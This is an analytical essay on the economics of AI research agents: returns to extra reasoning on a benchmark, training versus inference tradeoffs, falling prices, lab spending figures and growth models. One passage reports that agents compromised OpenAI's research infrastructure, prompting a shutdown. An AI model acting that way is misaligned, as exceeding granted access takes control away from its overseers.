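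Two other studies found little or no benefit. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) describes an agent that uses a statistical model of past results to choose each new test. On three tuning problems, its final results were similar whether extended reasoning was off or set to high. The agent had to write a rationale before every test, so it did some reasoning even with extended reasoning off. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), raising one agent's effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its token use from 69,600 to 170,500. The extra tokens reliably produced more code, but not better performance.

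Kirgis and colleagues saw a clearer difference between no reasoning and some. Before their $3,000 projects, they did trial runs using the same model without reasoning. The literature reviews and writing in those papers were so poor that the team did not send them to outside reviewers. The team tentatively expects more reasoning within each model call to help further, and doubts that more time or money would.

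I think the differences come mainly from how much there is to work out between experiments. If each test of a few settings returns one clean number, a statistical model can choose the next test about as well as a long chain of reasoning. More thought helps much more when a result is strange and has several possible causes, provided the AI is good enough to find the right one. *TasteVal*'s problems lie between these cases, so a modest gain from more thinking is plausible, though six problems are too few to establish it.

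### Faster to the same score

Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models in the main experiment. By this measure it was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best expert on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average expert attempt cost $9,123, about 32 times the model's $282. Most of the expert cost was salary, at $119 an hour. On the four problems where the developers plotted scores against spending, Opus 5.5 outscored people for less money throughout, so its expenditure horizon there is undefined.

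On the speedrun, Opus 4.8 fell behind people after $3,300. The difference between that result and *TasteVal*'s is partly due to a newer model and partly due to the starting point. The speedrun agents began with a heavily tuned program, while *TasteVal*'s problems are new and known techniques still bring large gains.

The rate of progress on the benchmark depends heavily on the metric. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7–5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. The final score has doubled every 14.6 months (8.4–29.8), with no significant change of pace.

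Both trends describe the same runs, and diminishing returns to experiments can reconcile them. Suppose the score grows as a power ε of the GPU-hours spent. A model that raises the score by a factor r then saves as much compute as a factor of r^(1/ε), which is large when ε is small. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose from 0.70 to 1.14 and the multiplier from 0.28 to 2.30. This gives

ε ≈ ln(1.14/0.70) / ln(2.30/0.28) ≈ 0.23,

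so doubling the experiment compute would raise the score by about 17%. The estimate is rough, because it combines averages over problems with very different curves.

The same calculation for the earlier period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, gives about 0.5. Scores were lower then, and an extra hour of experiments made more difference. Part of the drop in doubling time from 14 months to 3 months may therefore come from the shape of the curve. As models approach the level where experts had to work for many hours to gain a little, a steady rise in scores produces a rapid rise in the compute they save.

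Super-Think's gain also looks smaller when measured by the final score. With ε at 0.23, a 1.38-fold gain in compute efficiency raises the score by only about 8%, for 53% more money. The elasticity with respect to spending is 0.76 for the productivity of experiment compute and about 0.17 for the score. The first figure is relevant to a laboratory that wants to reach a known level of performance with fewer chips, and the second to one that wants a better result than anyone has achieved.

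Longer runs narrow the differences between models. If every run had stopped after 10 GPU-hours, the final score would have doubled every 11.6 months instead of every 14.6, but Opus 5.5's multiplier would have been between 2.0 and 2.4 at any cutoff of 10 GPU-hours or more. Newer models make better use of the later hours. After the first 30 GPU-hours, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved their chosen solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

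### Clean scores and known methods

Progress is easier to measure on *TasteVal*'s problems than in most research. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and the Researcher sees a score on validation data that closely matches the final test. To find out how much this helps, the developers removed the validation data, its scores and the scoring function from four problems, and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed.

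Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The interval for Opus 5.0's lower multiplier runs from 19% to 104% of its normal one. The experts had the scoring function and would presumably have done worse without it, so the lower figures understate how the models compare with people. In almost every run, the models built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often used public data that it thought would resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

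TasteVal is also limited in scale. Each problem fits on one H100 and the experiments run one after another, so a Researcher can study each result before choosing the next test. Frontier laboratories run many large experiments at once. Choosing a good batch is a different skill from choosing a good next step, and nobody has measured whether extra thinking helps as much with it. The developers think the multiplier for parallel work is probably growing faster than the one they measured.

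Better models also did not do better by inventing new methods. The developers had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions by originality. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier above 0.5 combined several published methods. Some changed the structure of a published method, but none contained a component new to the literature. A further check of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs found no inventions either.

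None of the human submissions invented a method either: 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified one. The absence of inventions may therefore reflect the size of the problems and the 40-hour budget as much as any weakness in the models. It also means the benchmark can't show whether more thinking produces ideas like Brunborg's n-gram hints.

Some mistakes seem easy for an agent to avoid with more care. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, which made it harder to abandon an idea halfway.

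*TasteVal* leaves out one part of research taste, choosing what to work on, but forecasts that use its growth rate have to assume that this part improves equally fast. Early results suggest that it lags. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared the proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions about as well as people did, but were far behind on specific approaches. A good idea that nobody else had in 2026 would score poorly on this test, so the test measures agreement with researchers better than originality.

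## More inference or a better model

On *TasteVal*, switching to a newer model improved results about as much as extra thinking did, for less money. Buyers face the same choice on many tasks, because a weaker model can often match a stronger one if it runs for longer. Each new model changes this trade-off, while researchers' pay changes slowly by comparison. How fast spending on agents can replace spending on researchers therefore depends mainly on how quickly new models reduce the inference needed for a given result.

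### What a larger training run saves

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI studied five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute, including repeated sampling and chain-of-thought reasoning. For most language tasks, they expected 10 to 100 times more inference compute to make up for about ten times less training compute. For tasks where a program can easily check answers, such as coding and formal mathematics, they expected 100,000 to a million times more inference compute to make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

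The tradeoff between inference and training also changed with the level of performance. In the board game Hex, weak agents needed about 40 times more search per move to make up for 10 times less training, while strong agents needed 13 times more search to make up for 40 times less training. At perfect play, search and training could no longer substitute for each other.

Developers can also use more training compute to reduce inference compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N per token, so a smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that about 16 times more training compute could cut inference compute fivefold at the same performance. Developers have since moved in this direction. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla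 (2026) found that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

The same study re-estimated the exchange rate for recent models to see whether extra inference could defeat a proposed legal limit on training compute. It grouped public benchmark runs by estimated training compute and output tokens, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, which is within the 2023 range. But the two token counts differ only 14-fold, or by about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

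Counting tokens also exaggerates how much inference compute the weaker model needs, because it uses less compute per token. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the compute for one use of a model grows with the square root of its training compute, so a model with ten times the training compute uses about 3.2 times as much per token. The weaker model then needs only 4.5 times the inference compute if the token ratio is 14, or 8 times if it is 25. The comparison also pools models from different years. Models with more training compute are probably newer on average, and some of their advantage will come from better methods. I would treat 1.4 as a rough figure for one exam at one score.

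Comparing two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, avoids the problem of dates because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger model had nine times more training compute and scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget, but the value of extra reasoning varied widely. For each tenfold increase in tokens, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but fewer points than the smaller one on tau2-bench. The larger model's advantage in using extra tokens tended to be greater on harder benchmarks, though each of these rates of gain comes from just two settings of reasoning effort.

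The trade also has limits. In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores leveled off beyond some number of tokens, although that number generally grew over time. The curves combine results from different models, so they don't show where any one model stops improving, and they leave out repeated attempts.

### When extra training is worth paying for

A developer trains a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it. Suppose a model costs T to train and M to run over its lifetime. A model with a tenth of the training that needs k times the inference for the same results is cheaper overall if

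T/10 + kM < T + M, or M < 0.9T/(k − 1).

With k = 25, the smaller model is cheaper only if M is below about 4% of T. With k = 4.5, the threshold is 26%. Lifetime inference for a widely used model is likely to exceed both thresholds. Ord notes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that major AI companies were already starting to spend more on serving their models than on training them.

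A laboratory with one hard research problem has already paid for its current model, and a larger training run could take months and cost far more than one project is worth. Buying more inference is then the obvious choice until the model's score levels off, even if it takes a lot of inference to match a small increase in training compute. The training run pays off when its benefits are spread over thousands of projects. Some growth models of AI research take a parameter from this tradeoff between training and inference.

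### The falling price of a fixed score

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. These early estimates used prices per token, so they did not account for the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, instead estimated the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied token counts by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Their main results cover models that improved on earlier ones in price or score.

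| Benchmark | Annual fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science exam) | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 4.7× | 0.7–32× |

Of the three benchmarks, the software one is closest to a research agent's work, and its interval is wide enough to include a price increase.

Prices can fall because the technology improves or because sellers accept lower margins. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep margins low. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test. Hardware became about 30% cheaper a year, which leaves roughly a threefold annual gain from better models and software. A laboratory that runs its own models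 doesn't pay the list price, so the 4.6-fold figure is probably a better guide to its costs than the faster price declines in the table.

Using a longer series, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found a faster decline. The price of reaching a given score fell an average of 13-fold a year across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with a new OpenAI reasoning model. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents. Prices fell fastest, by 75-fold a year, for scores that had only just become possible, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest developers may briefly charge a premium for a new level of ability before competitors catch up.

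These rates are probably too optimistic for research. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. It adds that models below some size likely cannot be capable general agents, however well they are trained.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on each benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. If a given amount of inference becomes ten times cheaper, but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much. Total spending is also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year.

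### What $1,000 buys a year later

Suppose the price of agent work falls tenfold in a year, so $1,000 buys what $10,000 used to. The log-linear agent from the first section scores 20 + 4 log₂(x/10) after x dollars, or 46.6 points for $1,000. A year later, it scores 20 + 4 log₂(1,000) = 59.9 points for the same money. The gain is 13.3 points at any level of spending, because a tenfold price cut equals log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings of spending.

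Suppose the same agent stops improving at 44 points, which it reaches after $640 of inference. A year later it reaches 44 points for $64, and the other $936 of a $1,000 budget adds nothing to the score. The buyer could instead use the $1,000 to run the agent on 15 similar problems, which is valuable if there are 15 worth solving. In a third case, next year's model is ten times cheaper and also plateaus higher, at 56 points.

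| Case | Score for $1,000 now | Score for $1,000 in a year | Cost of today's score in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear returns | 46.6 | 59.9 | $100 |
| Plateau stays at 44 | 44 | 44 | $64 |
| Plateau rises to 56 | 44 | 56 | $64 |

A fixed plateau is also why a cheaper scaffold would hardly have raised Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun.

The example assumes that every cost falls tenfold. But experiments made up most of the cost of METR's speedrun runs, and GPU time gets cheaper much more slowly than model output. If $800 of the $1,000 pays for GPUs that become 30% cheaper and $200 pays for tokens that become 90% cheaper, the same work costs $580 a year later. $1,000 then buys only 1.7 times as much work, and the log-linear agent gains 3.1 points instead of 13.3.

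### Lower prices or new abilities

A new model can reach the same scores as the old one with less spending, which shifts the score curve left, or it can reach scores that the old model could not. McFadyen and colleagues tried to separate these effects by comparing successive Claude and GPT models on individual tasks, usually with five attempts per task under each type of feedback. They measured reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts; efficiency, the number of output tokens it needs to solve those tasks; and reliability, how often it solves them.

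| Benchmark | Newer models solve more tasks | They use fewer tokens per solution | They solve tasks more reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TerminalBench | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierMath | Yes | No clear change | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | No clear change | Yes |
| HealthBench | Yes | Yes | No clear change |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks. It improved most on FrontierMath and the hacking challenges, where the gains came mostly from the harder tasks. Harder tasks take more tokens, so solving them might have made newer models look less efficient. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the efficiency comparison using only the tasks that every model could solve, and got broadly similar results.

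This is good evidence that newer models do more than cut the price of old results, but it doesn't show that older models would have failed however much was spent on inference. Suppose an old model solves a task in 5% of attempts. It has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts, so the task would almost always count as one it can't solve. But with a reliable verifier, 59 attempts would give it a 95% chance of at least one success. If a newer model usually succeeds on its first try, part of its apparent gain in capability is a large cut in the price of solving the task.

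The shapes of the curves help to separate the effect of more inference from that of a better model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than their successors, which suggests that more tokens in a single run would not have closed the gap. On the hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so some of the older ones might have solved more with more tokens.

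The number of tokens needed to reach a given benchmark score can also fall without a clear fall in the number needed to solve each problem. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. But McFadyen and colleagues found no clear fall in the tokens needed per solved FrontierMath problem. Their sample had only twelve problems, and they ran every model at high effort, while Epoch AI compared o4-mini at high effort with GPT-5.2 at low effort. A model that solves more problems can also reach 27% without using many tokens on the hard ones.

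Price indexes like Roodman and Bye's can track the price of reaching a score only after some model has reached it. They therefore don't measure the value of a first success, such as GPT-6 Astra's proofs of Erdős conjectures that other models failed to resolve.

### How much progress comes from larger bills

Ord argues that most of the recent improvement in reasoning models came from using more inference. The argument rests on a comparison of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, with an earlier version of Sonnet 3.5 that was probably its starting point. Ord drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different token budgets and read off its score at the number of tokens the older model used. Ord attributes the difference between the two models at that budget to training alone, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

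| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens, and the user has to pay for them on every question.

Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller effect over a wider range of models. On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost of a run fixed cut the yearly rate of improvement roughly in half, from 1.30 to 0.68 on a log-odds scale. The rate fell only from 2.6 to 2.2 on the mathematics test and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified. Even the GPQA result depends on which models they include. Controlling for price made no difference among the seven record-setting models, though seven are too few to separate the effect of price from that of time.

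Ord's percentages are not the only valid way to divide the credit between training and inference, because each made the other more effective. As Ord acknowledges, the longer reasoning raised scores only because reinforcement learning had taught the model to use it. Sonnet 3.5 would probably have gained far less than 28 points from the same 30-fold token budget. Without the extra tokens, Sonnet 3.7 would lose 82% of its gain on MATH, but without the extra training it might lose nearly all of it.

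Ord has also argued that further reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for inference. On OpenAI's chart for its first reasoning model, o1, 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and that better training methods can make scores rise much faster as reinforcement learning increases.

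Its main reply is that the high costs are temporary. If an AI system's first success at a task costs $50,000 and the price falls tenfold each year, the same task would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Greenblatt's objection also applies, since part of the rise in cost comes from agents taking on larger tasks.

I think Epoch AI is right about work that people want done repeatedly, such as building software. Research is different because a discovery only has to be made once. If a laboratory pays $50,000 to find a new training method and the same search costs $500 two years later, the laboratory benefits only because it can then afford to search for many other methods of similar difficulty.

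## What AI laboratories report about agent spending and research output

Each experiment described so far covers one task or a few. OpenAI and Anthropic use agents across most of their research, and both published figures on this use in 2026. Most of these figures measure activity, such as money spent or code written, and it is hard to infer research progress from them.

### OpenAI's spending on agents

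By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. These figures include managers and infrastructure staff, whom OpenAI counts as researchers.

The median was about $14 in late March, so it rose roughly 43-fold in under five months. The multiple depends heavily on the starting month. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reads OpenAI's chart as showing about $150 in June, which makes the rise since then only fourfold. Most of the increase came after late July, when Willison guesses staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

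These are API prices, which outside customers pay. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that OpenAI does not disclose its own cost of running the agents. The total bill also depends on the average, which is higher than the median. If a tenth of researchers spend at least $7,000 and the next 40% at least $600, the average is at least $940. If spending follows a log-normal distribution, the average is about $3,800. A junior researcher costs $1,200 a day at METR's rate of $150 an hour, so at list prices OpenAI's agents may cost from somewhat less than its researchers' time to about three times as much.

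OpenAI also reports its agents' total running time. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. The August figure is about 25 hours, equivalent to one agent running day and night for each person at work. The total includes all running time equally, whether an agent is retrying a broken script or finding a better optimizer.

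Two other OpenAI publications give growth rates for earlier periods. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of that model, covers compute and tokens across the company, and the other covers each department's use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| What OpenAI counted | Growth | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily spending | about 43× | Late March to mid-August 2026 | 26 days |
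| Median output tokens in the research department | 56× | November 2025 to June 2026 | 37 days |
| Agentic tokens across the company | about 22× | Six months to July 2026 | 41 days |
| Share of research compute used for internal coding inference | 100× | Six months to July 2026 | 27 days |

The last row is the closest to the input that growth models of AI research use, but those models use the share itself, and OpenAI gave only its growth. A share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect the research budget, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would mean agents were using half the chips. OpenAI cautions that these adoption figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

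### What OpenAI's agents achieved

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in data going back to January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its available compute grew too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. With that much more compute, researchers would probably have run more experiments even without agents.

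OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The success rates exclude sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine. They also depend on what researchers delegate, so they understate the agents' improvement if people hand over harder work as the agents get better, and overstate it if people learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

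In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, though high-level planning was still a very small part of their output. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because so few people came. This saves people time, which a count of experiments doesn't measure.

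OpenAI has reported a few results that are clearly worth money. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with cutting the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20% by rewriting kernels and making other changes. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, a small network that speeds up text generation, and improved efficiency by more than 15%. A 20% cut saves $200 million on every $1 billion of serving costs, enough to run many agents. But OpenAI doesn't report the total tokens, experiments or staff time this work required.

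### Anthropic's code, tasks and staff estimates

Anthropic's published figures mostly measure output. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because the measure counts lines of code without regard to quality.

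In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. This restriction matters because people with AI take on different tasks, and finishing a task much faster adds little value if it was hardly worth doing, as METR (2026) explains in a survey of 349 technical workers. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold. People can badly misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

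Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least an active collaborator in over 90% of it.

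The 26% figure is hard to convert into a speedup. If those tasks had taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, researchers could do everything else 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The index doesn't measure how much time collaboration saves on the remaining tasks, which could be much more than that or very little.

### From eight times the code to research speed

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. The calculation treats research labor as a combination of coding and everything else:

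U = M^β,

where U is the increase in a researcher's effective output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83. The formula assumes that AI speeds up nothing except coding. Kwa also tried versions in which coding and other work substitute for each other more or less easily, and U stayed close to 2.8.

Research speed also depends on compute. Greenblatt roughly estimates that research speed grows as labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so with compute held fixed, Kwa gets a speedup of 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. Two of the inputs are very uncertain. Kwa's β of 0.5 is an informal median of what colleagues find reasonable, and AI code may be wordier than human code. In METR's trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for that would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. The table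 applies Kwa's method to other values.

| Time spent coding before AI | Research speedup if code rose 8× | If code rose 4.4× |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 1.77 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 2.23 | 1.76 |

So the same eightfold increase could mean that research was moving 28% faster or more than twice as fast. Some of the new code may also be worth much less than the old. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Before Claude, Anthropic had not thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time, so they were probably worth less than that. Kwa's central estimate for U is 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the analysis.

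In August, Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR then spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the change to AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The two estimates are compatible because METR's includes every cause of faster progress, while Anthropic's includes only the help from AI.

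Outsiders can't check how METR reached its estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Why the figures don't give an exchange rate

OpenAI's numbers don't show that 43 times the spending bought three times the labor. Agent-workdays are another measure of input, so dividing spending by them gives only the price of an agent's workday. That price is about $300 at an average of $940 per researcher and about $1,200 at $3,800. If a person costs $1,200 a day, an agent's workday would have to be worth a quarter of a human workday to break even at the lower price and a full one at the higher price. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how much an agent's workday is worth.

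If we knew that OpenAI's research was moving 50% faster in August than in March, the elasticity of research speed with respect to agent spending would appear to be ln 1.5 / ln 43 ≈ 0.11. But if compute kept quadrupling every year, it grew 1.78-fold in those five months, which alone would speed up research by 30% using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45. That would leave a 16% speedup attributable to agents and lower the elasticity to 0.04. If better models would have added another 10% at the old level of spending, the elasticity would fall to about 0.01. The 50% figure is invented, but the corrections would be just as large in a real calculation.

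The summer of 2026 was also unusual at OpenAI. On 20 July the company temporarily shut down a training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply at about the time spending on agents began its steepest rise. When OpenAI restricted Astra further in August, compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. Researchers were changing what they worked on as well as how much they spent.

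Anthropic has published one result with both a cost and a score. It had a team of Claude agents work on an open AI safety problem, how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. If the researchers were paid $150 an hour, their time would have cost about $12,000, or $520 per percentage point, compared with $190 for the agents.

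That suggests the agents cost just over a third as much as the researchers, but the comparison leaves out the researchers' compute and the time people spent choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Like the speedrun, this problem had a clear score, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of Anthropic's research.

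### Measurements that would settle it

The simplest improvement would be for laboratories to publish the share of their research budget that goes to agents, experiments and staff each month. OpenAI must already have most of these numbers, since it calculated the 100-fold growth. The figures would show whether agents use a small or large share of chips, and whether their growth reduces spending on experiments.

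Measures of research output are harder to find. Both companies have recently published their pretraining loss over time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures a result rather than an activity, but it also falls when a company trains a larger model. It therefore measures research progress only after an adjustment for training compute, which makes it a measure of algorithmic efficiency. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, where much of the research now takes place.

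Even good data on both spending and output would not show whether the spending caused the output. Comparing heavy users of agents with light ones doesn't solve this problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, suggests that the tenfold gap at OpenAI exists because a few people are comfortable running many agents at once. Those people may also be better researchers, or have projects that suit agents.

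A laboratory could solve this by giving randomly chosen teams different agent budgets for a few months, with the same models and the same allowance for experiments. METR could not run a new trial comparing work with and without AI because developers were too unwilling to give up AI, but a smaller budget would be easier to accept than no AI at all.

The budgets would have to differ a lot. If the true elasticity were 0.1 and the natural logarithm of team output had a standard deviation of 0.5, doubling the budget would raise output by 7%, and a trial would need about 800 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A tenfold difference in budget would raise output by 26% and require only about 74 teams in each group, or fewer if each team worked under both budgets in turn. Teams would also have to keep their discoveries to themselves during the trial, so that those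 with small budgets didn't benefit from what better-funded teams found.

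## Growth models with agents as a research input

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show how much faster research goes for each extra dollar spent on agents. That rate matters beyond the laboratory's budget, because faster research also produces better agents. Two recent growth models by the same lead author treat agents very differently. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, agents search quickly but can find only some of the available improvements, so each new AI model speeds up research only briefly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats agents as a kind of labor that a laboratory can always buy more of, and works out when better agents would make AI progress accelerate on its own.

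### Apples within reach

In the apple-picking model, improving an algorithm is like picking apples from a tree, where each apple is an undiscovered improvement. Agents pick faster than people for the same money, but they can reach only the low apples, a share λ of the total, while people can reach them all. An apple counts as low if an agent can find it, even if a person would struggle to find it.

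Let r_H be the rate at which a dollar spent on people finds the apples still on the tree, and r_A the rate at which a dollar spent on agents finds the ones within their reach. After a laboratory spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples remaining is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

People and agents both reduce the first term, the low apples, but only people reduce the second. Agents working alone can therefore pick at most a share λ of the tree, however much is spent on running them.

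Suppose λ is 0.3, and $1,000 buys a rate of 0.01 from people and 0.1 from agents. At the start, $1,000 spent on people picks about 1% of the tree. The same sum spent on agents picks about 10% of the low apples, which is 3% of the tree, so the laboratory should start with agents. Their advantage shrinks as they clear the low branches. The laboratory should switch to people when the next dollar picks as many apples either way. After dividing both sides by e^(−r_H x_H), this happens when

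λr_A e^(−r_A x_A) = r_H [λe^(−r_A x_A) + 1 − λ].

Solving for x_A gives the switching budget:

x̄_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)].

The switching budget does not depend on spending on people, so it is the same for small and large projects. It is positive only if λr_A > r_H, meaning that agents find apples faster than people at the start. If λ were 0.05 in the example, agents would pick 0.5% of the tree for the first $1,000 and people would pick 1%, so the laboratory should not use agents at all.

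With λ at 0.3, the switching budget is 10 × ln(0.027/0.007) = 13.5, or $13,500. By then the agents have picked 22% of the tree, which would have taken people $25,100. The table compares three ways of spending $50,000.

| Use of $50,000 | Share of apples picked |
|---|---|
| All on agents | 29.8% |
| All on people | 39.3% |
| $13,500 on agents, then $36,500 on people | 46.0% |

The expenditure horizon of these agents is about $34,300, two and a half times the switching budget. A laboratory that spent that much on them would save nothing, because people would have made as much research progress for the same money.

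### One jump for each model

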